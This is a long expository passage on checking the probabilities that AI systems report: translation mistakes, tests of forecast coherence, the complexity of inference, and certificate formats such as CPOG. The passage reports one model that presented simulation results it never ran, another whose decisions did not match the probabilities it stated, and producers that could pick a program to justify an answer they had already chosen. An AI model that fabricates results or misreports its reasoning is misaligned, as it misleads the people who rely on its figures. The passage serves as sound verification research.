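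A language model can also be uncertain about which program to write, and Garg, Israel and colleagues (2026) use this uncertainty in *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*. In their example, a model has to add the smallest positive even number to the smallest prime and writes "0 + 2". Their method keeps the probabilities the model gave to other digits in place of the 0, so it can produce "2 + 2" without running the model again. These probabilities describe what the model might have written, not what is true of the world, but they could still be useful to a checker. If a model was nearly as likely to write the news program with two separate feeds as with one shared feed, a certificate for the shared-feed answer of 0.776 leaves out much of the model's uncertainty about which program to write.

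### Valid derivations that answer a different question

In the factory example, the part arrives if either supplier is on time, which has a probability of 0.78. If a translator writes "and" instead of "or", a mistake that Hoveyda and colleagues observed, the program gives 0.27, the probability that both suppliers are on time. The producer can supply a certificate for 0.27, and any correct checker will accept it, because the program implies 0.27. Kekatos and colleagues call this a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider it worse than no certificate, because it withstands scrutiny that a bare prediction would not.

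Such mistakes can enter at every step. Choosing the statements is difficult because ordinary sentences leave details unspecified. "Unemployment is falling" doesn't specify the period, the population or which revision of the statistics to use. Existing fact-checking software can replace "he" or "the company" with a name, but according to Kekatos and colleagues it doesn't resolve these other ambiguities. None of the works in their survey formally specifies how to put a claim into checkable form.

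A translator writing the rules can omit a dependence or another way for the claim to be true. It can also lose what a sentence suggests but doesn't state. "Some of the parts arrived" suggests that others did not, but the usual formula for "some" is also true if all of them arrived. Long claims need to be split into parts, but Kekatos and colleagues found no criterion for when a split preserves the truth of the original, and they describe the evidence on whether splitting helps as mixed.

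The query can be wrong even if the rest of the program is right. If the second supplier has already reported a delay, the manager needs the probability that the part arrives given that delay, which is 0.60. Without this evidence, the program returns 0.78.

There is little evidence on how often translation fails. Hoveyda and colleagues had no correct translations to compare theirs with, so they inspected a sample by hand and judged the quality satisfactory. Kekatos and colleagues know of a study that measures mistranslation in legal reasoning, but none that measures it in fact-checking. Good results on a task don't show that the translations are correct, because a system can get the right answer from a wrong formula.

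Mistakes that stop a solver from processing a formula are easy to catch. Logic-LM, a system that translates problems for a logical solver, returns the solver's error messages to the language model so that it can repair the formula. A formula with "and" in place of "or" produces no error, but a person could catch the mistake by testing cases. For example, the mistranslated program outputs "no" when the manager checks whether the part arrives if only the first supplier is on time, and the manager can see that this is wrong without reading any code. Such tests only find mistakes in the cases that somebody thinks to try.

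Another option is to avoid translation. ProoFVer, a fact-checking system that Kekatos and colleagues describe, changes the claim's wording step by step and labels each change with the logical relation between the old and new wording. The labels alone determine the verdict, so a reader can follow the proof in ordinary language. However, ProoFVer gives a verdict rather than a probability.

### Testing the numbers

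A ProbLog program accepts any probabilities between 0 and 1 for its independent facts and always produces a coherent distribution, which can hide incoherence in the system that supplied the probabilities. Suppose a language model assigns 0.8 to the news feed being accurate and, when asked separately, 0.9 to the claim. If the claim can be true only when the feed is accurate, these numbers are inconsistent, because the claim can't be more probable than the feed's accuracy. The program contains only the first number, so someone has to ask the model for the second and compare it with the probability the program computes for the claim.

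Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for such contradictions in forecasts of real events. They used 30 scenarios, ten for each of three requirements: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, a more demanding event can't be more probable than a less demanding one, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these answers:

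| Requirement | One question | Related question |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites add up to 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | It does not: 88% |
| More demanding events are no more probable | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | It controls at least 75%: 80% |
| Same event, same probability | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

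Contradictions like these allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone who holds the first pair of beliefs should be willing to pay 0.35 for a bet that returns 1 if there is a blockade and 0.88 for a bet that returns 1 if there isn't. Together, the two bets cost 1.23 and return 1 either way.

When the questions were asked in separate conversations, violation rates exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and requirement. When they were asked in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues counted every deviation, however small, and sampled the answers with some randomness, so part of the incoherence between conversations may be noise. Answers are more consistent within a conversation because the model's earlier answers are part of its input, and it can fit the next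 one to them. The later answers will then be consistent with the first even if the first is wrong.

One of their pairs shows that a coherence test can depend on translation. The two questions are whether courts will "block" certain restrictions on postal voting and whether they will "strike down" those restrictions. The test treats these as the same event, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen 2.5 32B gave 70% to the first and 60% to the second, which counts as a violation even though the answers are coherent if the phrases differ in this way. Gemini gave 30% and 35%, which is incoherent on either reading.

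Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures accuracy using problems with a known correct probability. Each problem lists past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and their outcomes, and asks for the probability of the outcome in a new case. When allowed to reason before answering, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models made no errors that would have led to a worse decision on problems with zero or one feature. With more features, errors in their probabilities began to lead to worse decisions.

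Some of these errors arose because the prompt didn't mention that, in the data, the probability depended only on how many features were present. The errors shrank when Sun and colleagues instead used the same data to calculate the correct answer from the specific features present. The language models' answers were probably based on a different but defensible assumption, which a written program would have made visible.

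In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) found more basic problems in smaller and older models. Accuracy changed when the researchers assigned the same frequencies to different labels, and it fell sharply when the models had to count raw observations in a long prompt. A producer that has records can avoid counting errors by using ordinary software to count them.

There are no records for many of the inputs. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) studied 210 everyday inferences, such as how likely it is that crops perished after a drought. They collected 25 to 30 human ratings for each inference and asked eight reasoning models for 30 ratings each. The models agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely. But they rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale, and their ratings of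 the same inference varied much less than people's. In a smaller test, more reasoning effort did not significantly change the typical rating.

The human ratings were reproducible, in that a new group's average ratings of 30 of the inferences correlated with the original averages at 0.98. That doesn't make the ratings correct, since nobody knows how often crops perish in the situations people imagined. People disagreed most about inferences whose average ratings were near the middle of the scale, and a single number from a language model would hide that disagreement. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal it either, because the model gives nearly the same answer each time.

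### Reasoning or reconstruction

In OrLog, the final score comes from the program, so the program can't be a justification that the system made up afterwards. If a chatbot instead answers "78%" first and then writes a program, the program may have no connection with the process that led to the answer.

Filbry and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the results of experiments on a protein and asked which of four invented types the protein belonged to. The exact probabilities had no simple formula. The model's answer set up the problem correctly and called for a simulation. The model had no means of running one, but it reported results as if it had. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote and ran a correct simulation.

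| Protein type | Reported without running code | With code | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.102 | 0.372 | 0.360 |
| Glycorectin | 0.008 | 0.214 | 0.216 |
| Luminase | 0.043 | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.847 | 0.266 | 0.261 |

Both descriptions of the method were sound, so a reader who checked only those would have accepted the invented numbers. Not every model invented numbers. Gemma 4 31B identified that it could not run code and used an approximation instead.

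The probability a system reports can also differ from the one that guides its decisions. Sun and colleagues asked separately for a probability and for a decision, with a stated penalty for each kind of mistake. GPT-5.5 often chose an action that didn't fit the probability it had reported. When they gave it the probability and let it reason first, it reliably chose the matching action. This suggests that in the separate tests it had acted on a different probability from the one it reported. In another experiment, training models only on decisions improved their decisions without correspondingly improving the probabilities they reported.

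A checker uses a certificate to verify that a program implies a given probability, regardless of how the producer arrived at the program. But the program's history matters to someone deciding whether to rely on it, because a producer that has already settled on an answer can look for a program that yields it. The versions of the news program that gave 0.776, 0.843 and 0.877 all look reasonable, and each can have a valid certificate.

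Similarly, even if a system's direct answers have been well calibrated for years, that record doesn't carry over to programs it writes afterwards to justify them. The simplest remedy is to have the system write the program first and report whatever the program computes. A second system could also translate the same claim into a program without access to the first system's number, although two similar language models may make the same mistakes.

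### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called Scientist AI that keeps the statements in ordinary language. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, an introduction by LawZero, the AI safety organisation developing the design, the Predictor gives rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 a probability of 0.05. Each statement names a variable that is either true or false, so the statements still define possible worlds, but nobody writes a separate program for each claim.

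The main purpose of the design is to prevent an AI system from acquiring goals of its own. A language model learns to continue human text, which includes flattery, deception and wishful thinking. Bengio and colleagues would instead sort the training data into facts and communication acts. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of executed code count as facts. They would record almost everything else as a communication act, which means recording only that someone said it. A claim by the Flat Earth Society, for example, becomes the fact that the society made the claim. Whether the claim is true is a separate, hidden variable, and the Predictor estimates its probability from all the evidence.

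The Predictor can answer directly or use an Explainer, which proposes other statements that bear on the query. The system then averages the Predictor's answers over the cases where those statements are true or false, weighting each case by its probability. In the news example, the Explainer might propose that the feed is accurate. If the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.8, and gives the claim 0.97 if the feed is accurate and 0 if it isn't, the average is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.776. With many proposed statements, the system would sample combinations of true and false values instead of going through every combination. It can return the statements along with the answer.

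A third party could read these statements and redo the averaging. But the inputs, 0.8 and 0.97, come from the Predictor, so they are elicited probabilities like those in OrLog. Bengio and colleagues accept that in practice the Predictor's probabilities will never be exactly consistent across all statements, so proposing a different set of statements could change the answer.

They do give a reason to expect the explanations to be more faithful than a chatbot's. The proposed statements help determine the final probability, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities, so it should also penalise a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion. They acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because the Predictor could have information that it can't express in words.

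The argument for accuracy depends on several assumptions:

- The sorting of facts from communication acts is reliable. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for it but no finished algorithm.
- The range of models that the system considers includes a correct one, and its starting probabilities are broad and neutral.
- The data are informative, and nobody has selected them in order to steer the system.
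- Hidden facts explain what people say better than imitation does, and the distinction between facts and communication acts carries over to subjects with few direct observations. Bengio and colleagues treat both as premises that need empirical testing.
- There is enough computing power, because the accuracy results describe what happens as data and computation grow without limit.

Even if all of this holds, the Predictor only approaches the probabilities that its data and starting assumptions justify. "Honest" in this design means that an answer's effects don't influence it, so an honest answer can still be wrong.

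The argument for safety also requires that training never reward the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Bengio and colleagues then prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training scores, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a million and the factor 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both the share and the factor should be small, but the proof does not give their values. The result also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or hazards that the data don't reveal.

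## Why computing the probability is hard

A program such as the news example determines a probability, but computing it can be hard. Listing the worlds is practical when there are only three facts. No known method is fast for every program, and there are strong reasons to believe that none exists. An AI system can therefore support its claim with an exact figure only if it has written a program whose probability can be computed in a reasonable time.

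### From a query to a weighted count

Weighted model counting adds up the weights of all possible worlds in which a formula is true. *Inference in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted CNF's* shows how to turn a ProbLog query into such a sum. In the news example, the two rules become one formula, under which the claim is true exactly when the feed is accurate and at least one report is faithful. The query adds the condition that the claim is true. Each fact gets the weight *p* when it is true and 1 − *p* when it is false, so the feed gets 0.8 when it is accurate and 0.2 when it is not. The claim gets the weight 1 either way, because the rules, not chance, determine whether it is true. Multiplying these weights gives each world the same probability as before, so the sum is again 0.776.

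Computing a conditional probability takes two weighted counts. The worlds in which the claim is true have a total weight of 0.776, and those in which the first report is also faithful have a total weight of 0.72. Given the claim, the first report is therefore faithful with probability 0.72/0.776, or about 93%. Markov logic needs two counts even for an unconditional probability, because it divides by Z, the total weight of all worlds, which is always 1 in ProbLog.

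Rules can form a loop, as when two websites each publish a story if the other does. The "exactly when" reading then allows a world in which both publish it although neither had a source. ProbLog excludes that world because nothing in it proves that either site published. The conversion therefore has to break such loops first, which can make the formula much longer.

Every additional fact doubles the number of worlds. A computer that handles a billion worlds per second would need about a second for 30 facts, 36 years for 60, and almost three times the age of the universe for 90. Some problems with many worlds are still easy. If a factory orders a part from a hundred independent suppliers and needs only one delivery, there are 2<sup>100</sup> worlds, but the probability of getting the part is simply 1 minus the product of the hundred failure probabilities. Computing the probability is hard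 in general because such a shortcut may not always exist.

### Counting solutions

An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For example, a satisfying assignment certifies that a formula is satisfiable. The class #P, pronounced "sharp P", contains the corresponding problems of counting the certificates. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P.

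Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Suppose each of several workers is qualified for some of the available jobs. A fast algorithm can find a way to give every worker a different job, if there is one, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting all such assignments is #P-hard. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) gives another example, formulas in which each condition joins only two statements with "or". It is easy to decide whether such a formula has a solution but hard to count its solutions. Seinosuke Toda later showed that a fast counting algorithm would let us solve every problem in NP and also answer questions of the form "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move that wins?", for any fixed number of moves.

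ProbLog can express all of these counting problems. If every statement in a formula has probability 0.5, all worlds are equally likely, and the probability of the formula is the share of worlds that satisfy it. For example, if a formula over 20 statements has probability 0.25, it has 262,144 solutions, a quarter of the 2^20 possible worlds. A method that could quickly compute probabilities for every ProbLog program could therefore quickly solve every problem in #P.

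Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, because even deciding whether a probability is above zero can require solving SAT. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that exact inference is as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. Fabio Cozman and Denis Mauá extended the analysis to probabilistic logic programs in 2017. For programs without variables in which no statement depends on its own negation, deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold is as hard as deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. If rules can be exceptions to each other, as in the Nixon example, and the answer is a range, each choice of facts can require its own NP-type search. Variables can make inference harder still, because a short program can stand for a huge one. A single rule with ten variables has 10<sup>20</sup> instances when there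 are a hundred individuals.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty. Without evidence, one can draw worlds at random and record how often the query is true. With evidence, one has to discard every sampled world that contradicts it, and if the evidence is improbable, almost no samples remain. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating conditional probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard for any error tolerance below 0.5.

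For example, suppose a formula combines 100 independent statements, each with probability 0.5, and a separate backup event has probability 2<sup>−200</sup>. The evidence is that the formula is true or the backup event has happened, and the query is whether the formula is true. If the formula has no solution, the answer is 0. If it has at least one, the formula's probability is at least 2<sup>−100</sup>, so much larger than the backup event's that the answer is almost exactly 1. Any method that can tell 0.1 from 0.9 here can therefore solve SAT.

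In 1997 Dagum and Luby found a fast randomised approximation for networks in which no conditional probability is close to 0. It does not cover networks with logical rules, because a rule that makes its conclusion certain gives the opposite a probability of 0.

### Worst cases and real models

All these results concern the worst case. They imply that a fast algorithm for every program is unlikely, but most programs that people or AI systems write could still be easy. The proofs rely on programs built to encode difficult formulas, and there is no particular reason to expect a model of late deliveries to resemble one. In OrLog, the search system described earlier, requests involve only a handful of statements for each candidate, so even listing every world would be quick.

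The results also assume that P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, with algorithms that their AI models had found. The hypothesis was that, for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition joins three statements or their negations, every additional statement multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor greater than 1, whatever the algorithm. According to Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal model discovered the core of the company's algorithm without human input. Within about a month, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass produced a shorter, self-contained proof of 18 pages, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

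Both companies' algorithms also count solutions, so they apply to inference. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the details in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. For *n* statements, and with any fixed limit on the length of each condition, the main factor in OpenAI's running time is

2<sup>O(n log log n / √(log n))</sup>

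The O hides a constant. Each additional statement still multiplies the work, but by a factor that shrinks towards 1 as formulas grow. That is far from polynomial time, so #P-hard problems remain hard. Fortnow adds that the travelling salesman problem gets no speedup, because translating it into 3-SAT introduces too many new variables. A ProbLog program could have the same problem if its conversion adds many statements.

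The discovery doesn't affect any calculation that anyone can carry out. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's parameters to work out when the algorithm starts to do better than trying every assignment. The version with the best bound needs at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Worst-case theory can therefore make a problem look easier than it is in practice, as well as harder.

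### The permanent and VP ≠ VNP

A result from November 2026 limits weighted counting without assuming that P and NP differ. It concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one cell per row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen numbers, and the permanent is the sum of these products. If the first row is *a*, *b* and the second is *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. If each cell pairs a worker with a job and contains 1 when the worker is qualified and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to fill the jobs. The determinant differs only in that it subtracts some of the products, giving *ad* − *bc* for the two-by-two table, but this difference makes it easy to compute.

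The permanent is the weighted count of a short formula. Each cell gets a statement whose weight is the cell's number when true and 1 when false, and the formula requires exactly one true statement in each row and each column. Every world that satisfies the formula corresponds to one of the choices above, and its weight is the product of the chosen numbers. For a ten-by-ten table, the formula consists of 920 short conditions, and 3,628,800 worlds satisfy it.

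These weights can be any numbers, but the same sum also appears when computing probabilities. If each statement is true independently with its own probability *p*, the chance that every row and column contains exactly one true statement is the permanent of the matrix of odds *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by the chance that no statement is true.

An algebraic circuit starts from the weights and fixed constants and only adds and multiplies, though it can reuse intermediate results. VP is the class of families of moderate-degree polynomials that circuits of polynomial size can compute. VNP contains sums of such polynomials over all true-or-false settings of some of their variables, and such a sum can have exponentially many terms. Valiant showed in the late 1970s that the permanent is as hard as anything in VNP, so the two classes are equal only if the permanent has circuits of polynomial size.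 On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that it has no such circuits, both verified in the proof-checking language Lean. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), in Computational Complexity, explains that Anthropic proved the circuits need size 2<sup>Ω((log n)<sup>4/3</sup>)</sup> for an *n*-by-*n* table, where Ω hides a constant, and this eventually exceeds every polynomial. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

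So no polynomial-size circuits of additions and multiplications compute all these weighted counts for arbitrary weights. This limits every inference method that turns a formula into a fixed sequence of such operations and then inserts the numbers. Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir had proved a much stronger bound in 1982 for circuits that never subtract. Such circuits need at least *n*(2<sup>n−1</sup> − 1) multiplications, which is 5,110 for a ten-by-ten table and about 22 trillion for a forty-by-forty one. The new theorem also covers circuits that subtract, which matters because subtraction makes the determinant easy to compute.

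The new lower bound is weak for tables of realistic size. If the hidden constant were 1, the bound for a table with a thousand rows and columns would be about three million operations, or three per cell. The best known method takes about 2<sup>n</sup> operations, and the number actually needed could be anywhere between the two.

The theorem also leaves P versus NP open. An ordinary program can inspect the digits of a number, branch, or exploit the fact that many weights are equal, and an algebraic circuit can't do any of this. A polynomial-time program might therefore still compute every permanent whose entries are 0 or 1. Fortnow illustrates the difference by noting that testing with random numbers quickly reveals whether an algebraic circuit of this kind computes anything other than zero, while the corresponding question for a logical formula is NP-complete. He thinks P versus NP is still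 far out of reach. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October result. He has since raised it to 96% and thinks a proof could come at any time.

The theorem doesn't rule out good estimates either. Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda showed in 2004 that a randomised algorithm can approximate the permanent of any table of non-negative numbers in polynomial time.

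### Shortcuts and their price

Many real models are easy to compute with because each statement interacts directly with only a few others. Suppose a message passes through 1,000 offices, and whether each office has it right depends only on whether the previous office did. A program can use the first office's probability to compute the second's, discard the first, and repeat this for each remaining office, which takes a few thousand operations in total.

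Treewidth measures how well this works in general. To find it, we draw a line between any two statements that appear in the same rule. We then remove the statements one at a time, each time joining the removed statement's remaining neighbours to one another. The treewidth is the largest number of neighbours any statement has when it is removed, using the order that keeps this number smallest. It is 1 for the chain of offices, but 30 for a 30-by-30 grid in which each statement interacts with those next to it. The work roughly doubles with each unit of treewidth, so the grid needs tables with about two billion rows.

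Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag argued in 2010 that no general method for Bayesian networks could largely avoid this amount of computation. Their proof assumed the exponential time hypothesis, so it no longer holds as it stands. The conclusion may still be true, since refuting the hypothesis undermines only the proof.

Some formulas with high treewidth are nevertheless easy because of their logical structure, which compilation can exploit. A compiled circuit rewrites a formula as a graph of ANDs and ORs under two conditions. The inputs of an AND have no statement in common, so their probabilities multiply. The inputs of an OR can't be true together, so their probabilities add. The news formula "feed and r1, or feed and r2" breaks the condition for ORs, since both parts can be true at once. A compiler can fix this by splitting on the first report:

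feed × (r1 + not-r1 × r2) = 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.776

The second report now counts only when the first has failed, so no case is counted twice. With ten reports, repeating the split gives a circuit of 19 additions and multiplications instead of 2,048 worlds. The circuit also stays valid when the probabilities change. If the feed's reliability falls to 0.6, evaluating the circuit again gives 0.6 × 0.97 = 0.582.

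Building the circuit is the hard part. Compilation can take exponential time, and the resulting circuit can be too large to store, as it must be for the forty-by-forty permanent. A producer could compile the formula once and hand over the circuit. However, *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* notes that existing compilers do not guarantee that their output matches the original formula, so the recipient also needs proof that it does.

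Lifted inference speeds up the computation when individuals are interchangeable. If each of a hundred reporters is honest with probability 0.9, there are 2<sup>100</sup> worlds, but for many queries only the number of honest reporters matters. That leaves 101 cases, and a short sum gives a probability of about 5.8% that at least 95 are honest. Guy Van den Broeck proved in 2011 that if each formula in a model mentions at most two individuals, as in "friends of smokers smoke", probabilities can be computed in time polynomial in the number of individuals. "A friend of a friend is a friend" mentions three, so his result does not cover it. Paul Beame and colleagues showed in 2015 that the computation is hard for some formulas that mention three individuals.

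This speedup requires the individuals to stay interchangeable. Van den Broeck and Jesse Davis found in 2012 that inference stays fast with evidence about single people, such as who smokes, but that evidence about pairs, such as who is friends with whom, can make the problem #P-hard again. A model of a real newsroom would contain plenty of evidence about pairs.

Nilesh Dalvi and Dan Suciu studied databases in which each entry is correct with its own independent probability, and queries that use only "and", "or" and "there is". They proved in 2012 that, depending on the form of the query, computing its probability either takes time polynomial in the size of the database or is #P-hard. For example, the probability for "Is there a solvent supplier with an open order?" is easy to compute. No two suppliers share an entry, so a program can handle each supplier separately and then combine the results.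 Adding an ordinary condition, that the order is for an approved part, makes the problem #P-hard. Each supplier may deliver many parts and each part may come from many suppliers, so the problem no longer splits into independent pieces.

### Could an AI be limited to tractable models?

A model is tractable if a program can compute its probabilities in polynomial time. One way to avoid hard computations would be to accept claims only in a language that guarantees tractability, such as Tractable Markov Logic, which Pedro Domingos and Austin Webb introduced in 2012. Users of this language describe objects by class and divide them into parts, which are independent of each other once the class is known. A machine's pump and valve can both depend on the type of machine, but a fault in the pump can't directly affect the valve unless the user builds their combined states into the classes.

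Researchers also restrict their models for this reason without using a special language. Garg and colleagues' method keeps a language model's uncertainty about parts of a program it has written. It covers only digits and operators that form a single token, the unit of text the model produces, because computing the probabilities for parts that span several tokens is #P-hard. The restricted version still improved accuracy by up to 7%.

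An AI system under such a restriction could not freely describe some ordinary situations, such as thirty suppliers that each use several of thirty ports, or an infection spreading through a dense network of contacts. It would also struggle with the claim that forty suspects committed forty burglaries, one each, because calculating the probability again involves the permanent. The obvious way to make such a model acceptable is to leave out some of the connections. In the news example, giving each report its own feed would simplify the calculation but return the wrong answer, 0.877. The restriction would then have replaced a computation that visibly fails to finish with an error in the model that no checker can detect.

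Restricting the compiled circuit is safer than restricting the language. The AI could write any program, but would have to supply a compiled circuit below a stated size. A model of ten suspects and ten burglaries would easily meet this limit, even though the general problem is hard. The AI would have to do the work of finding the circuit. If it found none small enough, it could report a range or an estimate without removing connections from the model.

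## Certificates for exact probabilities

Someone who receives a compiled circuit needs to know that it represents the original formula and that adding and multiplying its parts counts every world exactly once. CPOG (certified partitioned-operation graph) is a file format that stores a circuit along with evidence of both properties. Randal Bryant, Wojciech Nawrocki, Jeremy Avigad and Marijn Heule describe it in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*.

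### A certificate for the news example

In the news example, the claim is true in the worlds that meet two conditions:

1. The feed is accurate.
2. The first report or the second report is faithful.

The circuit for this formula has three operations, and the file gives each a name:

- A = (not r1) AND r2
- B = r1 OR A
- C = feed AND B

C is the output, and the checker has to confirm that C is true in every world that meets both conditions. Otherwise, the circuit leaves out a world. The certificate proves this by contradiction. Suppose a world meets both conditions but C is false. The feed is accurate, so B must be false, and therefore r1 and A are both false. Since r1 is false, A can be false only if r2 is also false. Then neither report is faithful, which contradicts condition 2. One line of the file records this argument by listing what to apply, in order: condition 1, four consequences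 of the definitions of A, B and C, and condition 2. The checker follows the list, so it doesn't have to search for an argument itself.

The checker must also prove the converse, because a circuit could include worlds that don't belong. It assumes that each condition fails in turn. If the feed is wrong, C is false. If neither report is faithful, A is false, so B is false, and therefore C is false. Every world in which C is true therefore meets both conditions.

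The two remaining checks ensure that a compiled circuit's arithmetic is valid. First, the inputs of an AND must share no statement. A's inputs involve different reports, and one of C's inputs involves the feed while the other involves the reports. Second, the inputs of an OR must never be true together. B's inputs are r1 and A, which can't both be true because A requires r1 to be false, so the certificate cites that part of A's definition.

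Computing the probability then takes one pass from the bottom of the circuit to the top. A has probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, B has 0.9 + 0.07 = 0.97, and C has 0.8 × 0.97 = 0.776.

All four checks are necessary. Each of the circuits below fails one of them and passes the other three:

| Faulty circuit | Result | Why the checker rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| feed AND r1 | 0.72 | It omits the world where only the second report is faithful |
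| feed | 0.80 | It includes the world where both reports are garbled |
| feed AND (r1 OR r2) | 1.28 | Both inputs of the OR can be true |
| NOT (NOT (feed AND r1) AND NOT (feed AND r2)) | 0.877 | Both inputs of the outer AND depend on the feed |

The last row shows the familiar mistake of counting the feed twice. The checker catches it because the formula contains only one feed. If the author had written two feeds into the formula, the checker would accept 0.877.

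The proof that the circuit matches the formula doesn't involve probabilities, so one certificate covers all input probabilities. It also covers the calculation of some conditional probabilities, such as the 93% chance that the first report is faithful given the claim. Leaving out the worlds where the first report is garbled reduces A to 0 and B to 0.9, and the same circuit then gives the 0.72 needed for that calculation.

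### What a recipient must trust

For larger formulas, a compiler called D4 builds the circuit and a separate program writes the proof. Both programs are complicated, but neither has to be correct, because a checker verifies their output. Bryant and the other developers used Lean to write the checker and the program that computes the final sum, and to prove that if the checker accepts a file, the circuit is equivalent to the formula and the sum is the formula's weighted count.

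| Component | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| D4 or the proof-writing program | The checker rejects the certificate |
| The checker's rules or the final sum | A false probability could pass, but the proof in Lean rules this out |
| The code that reads the files | The checker could verify a different formula; a user can print what it read and compare |
| Lean's logical core, its compiler, and its fast routines for numbers and lists | A false probability could pass |
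| The formula and the input probabilities | The certificate is valid but answers a different question |

Writing the proof in Lean exposed a flaw in the format. It allowed the conditions of the formula itself to be used as evidence that two inputs of an OR exclude each other. Such evidence shows only that the inputs exclude each other in worlds where the formula holds, but addition requires this in every world. A dishonest producer could have gotten a wrong circuit accepted this way. The developers fixed the flaw by allowing only the definitions of the operations as evidence.

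The theorem in Lean applies only to statements whose weights for true and false add up to 1, as they do for ProbLog's probabilistic facts. Other weights need rescaling. For example, if the formula has a separate statement for the claim, with weight 1 for true and 1 for false, the user changes both weights to 0.5 and doubles the result. Markov logic weights need a similar adjustment.

### The cost of certifying a circuit

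Bryant's team tested CPOG on the 180 distinct public formulas from the 2022 model counting competitions. Each formula had between 250 and 2.75 million conditions. D4 compiled 123 of them within 4,000 seconds. The team produced and checked a complete certificate for 111 of those, allowing up to 10,000 seconds for the steps after compilation.

For another seven, they could prove only that every world in the circuit satisfies the formula, which makes the circuit's total a certified lower bound on the probability. The remaining five, which included some of the largest circuits, got no certificate.

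Certification, which included writing the proof, checking it and computing the count, took a median of 12.5 times as long as D4 had needed to compile the formula, and 177 times as long in the worst case. The ratio was highest for formulas with very few solutions, because most of the proof then has to show that there are no others. SAT solvers, by comparison, slow down only slightly when they write proofs. The median certificate contained 2.29 times as many conditions as the circuit's definitions alone, but some files exceeded 150 gigabytes.

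These times come from a fast checker written in C, which nobody had proved correct. The checker written in Lean was typically about 3.5 times slower on all but the smallest problems, and the ratio didn't increase as the proofs grew.

The developers never saw D4 produce a wrong circuit in thousands of runs, so someone who runs D4 on their own computer might reasonably skip the certificate. But someone who gets a circuit from an AI system doesn't know whether the system ran D4 at all.

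### Other formats

Two older formats do a similar job. CD4 is a modified version of D4 that adds notes to its circuit and writes a list of proof steps, which two separate programs then check. MICE follows the steps of a typical model counter and derives the counts of larger formulas from those of smaller ones. Bryant's team compared both with CPOG under a limit of 1,000 seconds per formula:

| | CD4 and CPOG | MICE and CPOG |
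|---|---|---|
| Formulas tested | 123 | 90 |
| Both finished | 82 | 75 |
| Only the older format finished | 26 | 1 |
| Only CPOG finished | 2 | 7 |
| Neither finished | 13 | 7 |
| Typical speed when both finished | CD4 7.8 times faster | CPOG 7.7 times faster |

CD4 is the fastest of the three, but its checks had a serious flaw. One of its checking programs came from SAT solving, where a proof step must preserve whether a solution exists but can change the number of solutions. For example, a formula that requires "A or B" and leaves C free has six solutions. Adding "if A, then C" keeps it satisfiable, because C can always be true, but leaves only four solutions. Bryant's team confirmed that a malicious compiler could use such steps to get a wrong circuit accepted. They fixed the flaw by restricting the program to steps that preserve every solution, but nobody has proved that the rest of CD4's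 method is sound.

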